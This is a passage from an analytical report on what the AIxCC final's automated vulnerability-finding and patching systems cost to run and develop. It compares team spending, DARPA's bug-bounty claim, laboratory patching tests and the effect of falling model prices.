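If the dollar totals came from bills and the token totals from incomplete logs, a team whose logs had large gaps would seem to have paid a very high price per token. Fuzzing Brain spent $12,200, or about $29 per million logged input tokens, compared with 62 cents for Shellphish. But this difference does not settle where the totals came from, because Fuzzing Brain made heavy use of Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and its spending also covered output tokens.

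If the dollar figures come from telemetry, they are more likely to be too low than too high, since every lost log entry lowers the recorded spending. If the logs missed half of each team's model spending, the seven teams' LLM total would be $157,600 instead of $78,800, and the cost per team find would rise from $1,750 to about $2,140. Trail of Bits spent more on models than on machines, so its total would rise by 53%, while 42-b3yond-6ug's would rise by 3%. Gaps in the logs could therefore change how the teams compare more than they change the average.

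Logging can fail under load. Team Atlanta sent its model calls through LiteLLM, a program that enforced the spending limits and recorded every request and response. The team recalls restarting it often because it could not keep up. The restarts must have happened before the scored round, when people could still intervene, and there is no evidence that LiteLLM lost records during that round.

### The missing breakdown

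Nobody has published a breakdown of the spending by challenge, by phase of the round, or between finding vulnerabilities and patching them. Some of the data must exist, because Atlantis issued a separate model key to each module for each challenge.

Spending figures for each phase would show how much the systems' failures cost. Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase, but its machines may have kept running. If so, part of its $18,500 compute spending was wasted. Zhang and colleagues found that third-phase telemetry from Theori's RoboDuck reported model activity on first-phase challenges, whose deadlines had long passed. If those calls were real, Theori was paying for work that could no longer score.

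On 8 August 2025, DARPA promised to release the competition's telemetry "in the coming weeks". AIxCC slides from that day's prize ceremony gave October as the release date for the data and telemetry, provided the organisers had first reported the flaws to maintainers. On 9 August, Trail of Bits wrote that even the competitors did not yet have all of it.

The release then slipped well past October. In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer*, the web page meant for the competition's benchmark data, still had only a "Coming soon" notice, which cited unfinished disclosures. In August 2026, the AI Cyber Challenge archive offered the code of all seven systems, the organisers' server and scoring software, and a viewer for the challenge codebases, but listed no telemetry or spending data. Zhang and colleagues have tied the release of their data to DARPA's timetable.

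The full logs contain prompts and replies that could describe unfixed flaws, which is a good reason to withhold them while disclosures are unfinished. That reason is weaker for a table of spending in dollars by phase or type of work, which would reveal very little about any particular flaw.

### Development money and rehearsals

The teams had far larger budgets for computing and language models for preparing their systems than for the scored round. The table shows the most each team could spend outside that round, but nobody has published how much they spent.

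| Funding outside the scored round | Per team | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Azure for development | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Azure in the three exhibition rounds | $90,000 | $630,000 |
| Model calls in the three exhibition rounds | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Model credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |

Each team had a combined budget of $140,000 for the exhibition rounds, slightly more than the $135,000 for the scored round. Actual spending may have been much lower, as it was for Buttercup in the first exhibition round.

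The last two rows may overlap. Each of the three companies gave every team $50,000 in credits. When it announced the scoring guide that March, DARPA (2025) described these credits as support for developing the systems. The organisers may also have used them to cover model calls in the exhibition and scored rounds, whose model budgets came to $100,000 per team. Each team had about $290,000 for computing and models outside the scored round if the credits covered those calls, or $390,000 if they were separate. Either amount is at least twice the scored-round budget.

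(CyberScoop's report that Microsoft also gave $350,000 in model credits for the final does not match either of DARPA's announcements, which name only the other three companies.)

Salaries probably cost more than any of this. Each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal to spend a year improving its system. The seven awards total $14 million, 39 times the cost of running the systems in the scored round. Because the award didn't depend on team size, it is a poor measure of what any one system cost to build. Zhang and colleagues describe Fuzzing Brain as one of the smallest teams and Team Atlanta and Shellphish as large ones. Some team members also had university or company jobs, and their employers may have paid part of the cost.

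Trail of Bits writes that the seven systems together took "thousands of hours" of research and engineering. That cannot be a careful estimate, because just ten people working full time for a year would put in about 20,000 hours.

The final's $8.5 million in prizes was a cost to the competition's sponsors, and none of it paid for running the systems in the round. It works out to about $157,000 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities that the teams found, but the organisers awarded the money by rank. In March 2025, DARPA put the prizes for the whole competition at more than $29 million. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, puts the total at $30.5 million, which may include the $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H added in August 2025 for putting the systems to practical use.

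Some of Team Atlanta's development work went into rehearsals. The team prepared more than 50 benchmark projects, ran Atlantis against a test version of the organisers' server, and held four full rounds of its own in addition to the three exhibition rounds.

The most valuable test, a few hours before the final submission, showed that Atlantis could not patch anything on the organisers' server. The rules banned patches that changed a harness, so the patching module blocked changes to any file with "fuzz" in its path. This had worked in the team's own tests, but on the organisers' server every challenge was in a directory whose name began with "ossfuzz". A team member noticed "Permission denied" errors in the logs, and the team called its patching developers in South Korea at 3 a.m. They fixed the fault within an hour.

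Without patches, Atlantis would have kept about 86 points for its PoVs and SARIF assessments, plus at most eight for bundles that linked the two. It would have placed sixth instead of first and spent about four times as much per point. The scored-round totals do not include the cost of the testing that prevented this.

The scored-round spending also excludes the cost of training custom models, because only running them counted towards the Azure budget. Team Atlanta adapted Meta's Llama to find relevant code for its patching agents. The team that adapted an open model but never deployed it has none of that work in its scored-round spending. Teams that used a custom model had to tell the organisers what computing was needed to reproduce it. Those descriptions could be used to estimate the training cost, but no published account gives a dollar figure.

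### Work that other people did

The finalists' systems started with code that was ready to test. The 24 scored codebases came with standard tools for building the software and running inputs through it. They also came with harnesses, 301 in total if you add up the counts Zhang and colleagues give for each codebase. Some of the harnesses and tools came from the open-source projects and from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, and the organisers added more.

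A project that already uses OSS-Fuzz has much of the harness and build setup that a system like Atlantis needs to prove a vulnerability. For any other project, someone would first have to write harnesses and get the build working. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could ask the systems to do both jobs. The organisers have released SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses automatically, but the finalists' spending doesn't show what it costs to use.

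The organisers also checked the results at no charge to the teams, and the guide provided for automatic tests and, after the round, human review. DARPA has not published the cost of these checks, but laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate for the human review. Their reviewers spent two person-weeks on 110 patches that had passed every automatic test, or about 44 minutes per patch, assuming a 40-hour week.

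At the same rate, reviewing the 202 patches that counted towards the finalists' accuracy would take about 147 hours. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, an illustrative figure, that is $14,700, or about $150 for each of the 99 accepted patches. This is much less than the $3,590 the teams spent per accepted patch, but about 40 times the $3.62 in model calls that Claude Code needed per correct patch in the laboratory, when it already had a working PoV. Review makes up a larger share of the total cost as finding and patching get cheaper.

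The teams found 79 distinct vulnerabilities in the final. The organisers had planted 54 of them in their own copies of the software, so those flaws never existed in the public versions and nobody had to contact a maintainer about them. In ordinary use, someone has to work out whether each find is a real flaw or a false alarm.

Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosure of the real flaws found in the final with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and Ada Logics. None of the three has published the hours or cost involved. There were fewer than 30 issues, but disclosing the flaws was still holding up the data release in March 2026, seven months after the ceremony.

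Maintainers then had to read the reports, decide whether each issue mattered, and review any proposed fix. The teams supplied patches for only about half of the real flaws, which left maintainers to write the rest. According to DARPA, maintainers had already found and fixed one of the vulnerabilities during the competition, so the report saved them no work.

### When development cost matters

Whether to include development costs depends on how much a system is used. Fuzzing Brain found 28 vulnerabilities in the scored round at a cost of $2,690 each. If its $2 million award is taken as its development cost, that adds about $71,400 per vulnerability, and scored-round spending becomes a small part of the total.

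The system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the competition, according to a short summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The table divides the $2 million by the original 28 vulnerabilities, then by all 90, and then by two larger numbers. It assumes that the cost of finding each one stays at $2,690.

| Total finds | Development cost per find | Development and running cost per find |
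|---|---|---|
| 28 (scored round only) | $71,400 | $74,100 |
| 90 (with the 62 later finds) | $22,200 | $24,900 |
| 743 | $2,690 | $5,380 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $2,890 |

Developing the system costs as much as running it for about 743 finds, more than eight times as many as Fuzzing Brain appears to have made. Over 10,000 finds, development would add only 7% to the running cost.

The assumption of a constant running cost is weak. Model prices have fallen since 2025, and with a lower running cost per find, it would take more finds for total running costs to equal the $2 million development cost. At $500 per find, for example, it would take 4,000. Later finds may also come from a newer version of the system, whose development would add to the $2 million.

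A government deciding whether to fund another set of systems should count the full development cost. A company that downloads a finalist's system can ignore that cost, because DARPA and the teams have already paid it, but would still have to adapt the system to its own software, which may be expensive. DARPA and ARPA-H offered each finalist another $200,000 for that kind of work, nearly four times what the average team spent in the scored round.

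## How far the figures can be compared

Theori and Trail of Bits each scored more points than three of their rivals and spent less money. But the figures do not show which of the two had the more efficient system, and they do not support DARPA's claim that the finalists' systems work for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods. Costs reported for later tests of similar systems are much lower, but most of those figures are for easier work or leave out the cost of computing.

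### Cost per point as a measure of efficiency

When Trail of Bits published its spending table, it described Buttercup's $181 per point as "remarkable efficiency" and took the figure as proof that a system this good does not need a massive investment in infrastructure. Theori spent less per point, at $151.

The teams' figures can reasonably be compared because all seven had the same challenges and deadlines, and the organisers priced everyone's model calls at the same list prices. But a system's cost per point also depends on whether it kept running and on what its designers were trying to achieve.

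Buttercup and RoboDuck, the two cheapest systems per point, both stopped partway through the round, which could have raised or lowered their cost per point. Buttercup earned about 7.8 points for each vulnerability it found, and at least nine planted vulnerabilities appeared after it stopped. If it had kept running and earned that average on six of them, it would have scored about 266. With the same total spending, its cost per point would have been $149, slightly less than RoboDuck's. If its spending had risen by half, the cost would have been $223 per point.

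The rules also gave teams no reason to save money. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PatchIsland* that the patching component of Atlantis costs more to run than the rival patchers they tested. They had assumed that model credits would be plentiful, as they were in the competition. The component runs its preferred agent first and uses others when that one fails. In their tests, the preferred agent produced 91% of the successful patches. A team trying to keep its cost per point down might have left out some of the other agents.

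Later points may cost more than early ones. Team Atlanta scored 173.4 points more than Trail of Bits and spent $63,700 more, or $367 per extra point, twice Buttercup's average. Buttercup might therefore have cost much more per point if its team had tried to match Team Atlanta's score. But many of the late challenges were easy, so Atlantis may have earned some of its extra points cheaply while Buttercup was out of action. Without spending figures for each phase, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

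Luck also limits the comparison, because each system ran the scored round only once. Language models can give different answers to the same request. When Kim, Min and colleagues ran each of five patching agents repeatedly on the same vulnerabilities, most agents kept adding new successes for several runs. Nobody knows how much a finalist's score would have varied if the organisers had repeated the round, so the 20% difference between $151 and $181 could be due to chance.

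Even so, Trail of Bits and Theori both scored higher and spent less than All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, so their advantage over these teams does not depend on how much a point is worth. The comparison with 42-b3yond-6ug is weak because of that team's submission bug. Fuzzing Brain, a better comparison, spent $35,800 more than Trail of Bits and scored 65.7 fewer points, even though Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, stopped early. No team gained anything by saving money, so Trail of Bits had no reason to give up points to spend less.

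The company's point about infrastructure needs more qualification. At Team Atlanta's planned price of 7 cents per core-hour, Buttercup's $18,500 compute spend would have paid for about 1,850 cores running for the whole round. That is modest compared with Atlantis but far more than most open-source projects have. Trail of Bits also offers a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, but the figure of $181 per point comes from the cloud version.

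### DARPA's comparison with bug bounties

DARPA wrote on its results page that the competitors had produced valuable bug reports and patches "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods", at about $152 per competition task. It was comparing this cost with bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay to outside researchers who report flaws. DARPA said these can range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

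DARPA's comparison with bounties uses different units, because a bounty normally pays once for one vulnerability, whereas a system could have four task successes for the same vulnerability. Measured per vulnerability, the finalists' costs fall inside DARPA's range for bounties. They spent $1,750 per vulnerability if each team's finds are counted separately, and about $6,650 per distinct planted vulnerability found. Both amounts are well below a $50,000 bounty but well above a $500 one. DARPA does not give an average bounty, so its comparison cannot establish whether the systems cost less than bounties overall.

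Bounties also pay for flaws in software that people use, and the amount usually depends on how serious the flaw is. Most of the flaws the finalists found were planted, and a PoV only had to make the program fail through a harness. The work on the 12 challenges with no planted vulnerabilities was the closest the final came to a search of ordinary software. If spending is divided equally among the challenges, the two real flaws found in those 12 cost about $45,000 each. Two finds are too few for a reliable average, but they illustrate a difference in risk. A company that runs one of these systems pays for the search even if it finds nothing, when it would owe no reward under a bounty.

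The two amounts leave out different costs. The finalists' spending excludes the cost of developing the systems, preparing harnesses and checking results. A bounty is meant to reward researchers for their time, so it covers more of the cost of finding the flaw, but it excludes what the organisation spends on reading reports, which can be substantial. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the curl project, whose code was also in the final, closed its bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. A system that supplies a working PoV with each report would make the reviewers' job easier.

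DARPA's comparison is unfair to the finalists in one respect, because a bounty usually pays only for a report, while the finalists' spending also paid for patches. However, their patches may be less reliable for real flaws than for planted ones. After the final, Kim, Min and colleagues examined the 42 patches that Team Atlanta had submitted. They found that 27 of the 28 patches for planted vulnerabilities were correct, but only four of the 14 for other flaws, some of which the organisers had introduced by accident. They believe the difference arose because the other flaws had no functional tests designed around them. A cost per accepted patch based mostly on planted vulnerabilities may therefore underestimate the cost of patching in ordinary use.

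A proper test of DARPA's claim would compare the full cost per confirmed flaw when human experts and the systems work on the same code. The published results of the final include no such test.

### Simpler tools in the laboratory

Ordinary fuzzing, also a traditional method, was probably cheaper than the finalists' systems for the vulnerabilities it could find. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, it found 34 planted vulnerabilities at a computing cost of about $18 each. The two patching agents were also cheap, with model calls costing $3.62 per vulnerability patched for Claude Code and $7.15 for MultiRetrieval.

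These costs are low partly because the researchers fuzzed only the relevant harnesses, gave the patching agents a working PoV each time, and stopped the fuzzer once it had found everything they expected. None of the tools had to divide machines among dozens of harnesses, recognise duplicates or decide what to work on next. The researchers also counted a vulnerability as solved if any of three runs succeeded, while the finalists had only one attempt at the round.

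Fuzzing without knowing where to look would have cost roughly $6,800, based on the published harness counts. Counting a codebase's harnesses once for every challenge based on it gives about 550 in the delta scans and 230 in the full scans. Running each on 16 cores for the whole window would take about 97,000 core-hours. If one such run found the same 34 vulnerabilities, each would cost about $200 instead of $18. That is still far below the finalists' $1,750 per team find, although the estimate leaves out the work of building the software and sorting the crashes.

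The finalists' extra spending paid for finding vulnerabilities that were harder to detect. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted vulnerabilities in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow complicated formats. Together, the finalists found all but two of the vulnerabilities that fuzzing found, plus 22 others. Fifteen of those 22 were in delta scans, where a language model could use the change to the code as a clue.

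The patching tests are harder to compare with the final. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and made three runs on each of the 63 vulnerabilities. Each run cost an average of 63 cents with Claude Code and $1.17 with MultiRetrieval.

MultiRetrieval is also one of the agents in Atlantis, so its results show how much the conditions affect spending. If Atlantis divided its spending as planned, its patching component spent about $235 on model calls per accepted patch, 33 times what MultiRetrieval spent in the laboratory. In the competition, the component had to handle duplicate crashes and flaws it could not fix, and it could use several other agents when one failed.

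Low costs per patch can also mislead when nobody checks the patches. Human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's laboratory patches and 46% of MultiRetrieval's, though the rejected patches had all passed the automatic tests. Some only hid the crash, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should never have been endless. One patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Without human review, Claude Code would have seemed to fix 53 vulnerabilities at $2.26 each, when it had fixed only 33, at $3.62 each.

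Newer models have the same problem. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents, including those of the top three AIxCC teams, on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The best three of the 11 stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases, but they solved only about half of the tasks when the researchers also tried other inputs that could trigger the flaw and checked that the program still behaved correctly. On average, testing with only the original input inflated the 11 agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83. At that rate, an apparent cost of $5 per patch becomes about $9 per correct patch.

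A larger budget would not have closed the gap. Shen and colleagues found that the agents' results stopped improving well before five times the normal budget, and that 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

### How falling prices change the comparison

The finalists used 2025 models at 2025 prices. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the price of text from models of equal performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year.

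None of these estimates measures the cost of finding or patching vulnerabilities. But choosing a different one would change the finalists' total only a little, because 78% of their spending went on computing rather than language models. The table shows what the same work would cost in early December 2026, about 17 months after the scored round, if only model prices had changed. The last column assumes that model calls are free.

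| | 2025 prices | 3.23-fold annual fall | 13-fold annual fall | Free model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM spend, all seven | $78,800 | $15,000 | $2,100 | $0 |
| Total spend, all seven | $355,400 | $291,600 | $278,700 | $276,600 |
| Cost per team find | $1,750 | $1,440 | $1,370 | $1,360 |
| Team Atlanta, cost per point | $263 | $202 | $190 | $188 |
| Trail of Bits, cost per point | $181 | $103 | $87 | $84 |
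| Theori, cost per point | $151 | $107 | $98 | $96 |

If the language models were free, the total would fall by only 22%, so dividing the whole cost per vulnerability by 13 for each year since the final would greatly exaggerate the saving.

Trail of Bits spent more on models than on machines, so it would benefit more than Theori from a fall in model prices. If those prices fell by about 71%, Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, would cost less per point than Theori's RoboDuck, with no change to either system. Theori's lead on cost per point therefore depends partly on model prices in the summer of 2025.

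The table keeps the amount of work fixed, which is unlikely in practice. A better model might find a flaw with much less fuzzing and so reduce the computing bill as well. A team might also use the lower prices to make many more model calls. Cheaper models would not reduce the cost of having people review the patches.

### Later runs of the finalists' systems

Rerunning a finalist's complete system with current models would be a better guide to today's costs, but the tests published in 2026 cover only parts of these systems, or versions that their teams had substantially changed.

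The Fuzzing Brain team built a new version of its system and tested it on 40 vulnerabilities from the final. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that the new version found 36 of them for $1,785.60, or about $50 each. This figure probably covers only model calls, because the paper gives it alongside the number of tokens used (526 million). In the final, the original system spent about $436 per find on model calls, including those for patching, so on that basis the cost fell about ninefold. Comparing the new figure with the original's full cost of $2,690 per find gives a 54-fold drop, which probably overstates the savings.

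The new version was also far better at finding the vulnerabilities. The original found 14 of the same 40, and Team Atlanta's system found 29. Claude Code, which isn't designed specifically for security work, found 26. The 40 may be a selective sample. The number of vulnerabilities planted in C was also 40, so these may all be in C, the language in which ordinary fuzzing did best.

Any system rerun on the competition's challenges has another advantage over the original systems, because the challenges are now public. Developers can study them while improving a system, and newer models may have been trained on them. Shen and colleagues found evidence of such memorisation on an older set of public vulnerabilities, where an average of 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' original ones. The final's vulnerabilities were written by hand, but this protects less against memorisation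 now that they have been published.

Chin and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for unknown bugs in the public versions of eight open-source projects. They adapted the three bug-finding modules of Atlantis to run on a single 32-core machine, whereas the competition version needed more than 20 Azure machines. Each search ran for up to 24 hours, with up to $50 for model calls. They found ten new bugs, three of them high-severity.

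The paper reports spending limits but not actual spending, so its results give only a rough maximum. With one search per project, the model calls cost at most $400. Renting the machine at Team Atlanta's planned price per core-hour would have added about $430. Together, these come to at most $83 per bug, or about $210 for each of the four bugs that maintainers had fixed or confirmed when the paper appeared. Any further model calls for writing patches would add to this.

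This cost is much less than the $2,400 that Team Atlanta spent per find in the competition, but the work was different. The researchers chose the projects themselves, including some that had only recently begun regular fuzzing, and did not have to score points within six or 12 hours. Each search used 16 cores, so a full day came to 384 core-hours, about 2% of what Team Atlanta had planned for one competition challenge. The low cost suggests that much smaller searches can still find real bugs, but it does not show that the small version would have matched the original's score.

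Adapting the software took more than eight person-days for the three bug-finding modules. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that work would cost at least $6,400, nearly eight times the maximum running cost of the eight searches. A user who adapts a system once and runs it for years can spread that cost over many more bugs. Chin and colleagues, citing Theori's released code, warn that a system without spending limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

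There is no dollar cost for a rerun of the whole Buttercup system, only a later test of its patching component. Kim, Min and colleagues ran that component and those of Atlantis and RoboDuck on one 16-core machine, using 92 planted vulnerabilities that the organisers had released after the competition. The Atlantis component produced patches that passed the automatic tests for 84 of them. The paper's results table gives 57 for Buttercup and 16 for RoboDuck, but its text gives the 57 to RoboDuck.

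The test may also have disadvantaged both rivals, because the researchers had to separate the patching components from systems designed to work as a whole. Some failures came from software that would not build or crashes that the component could not reproduce, rather than from patches that did not work.
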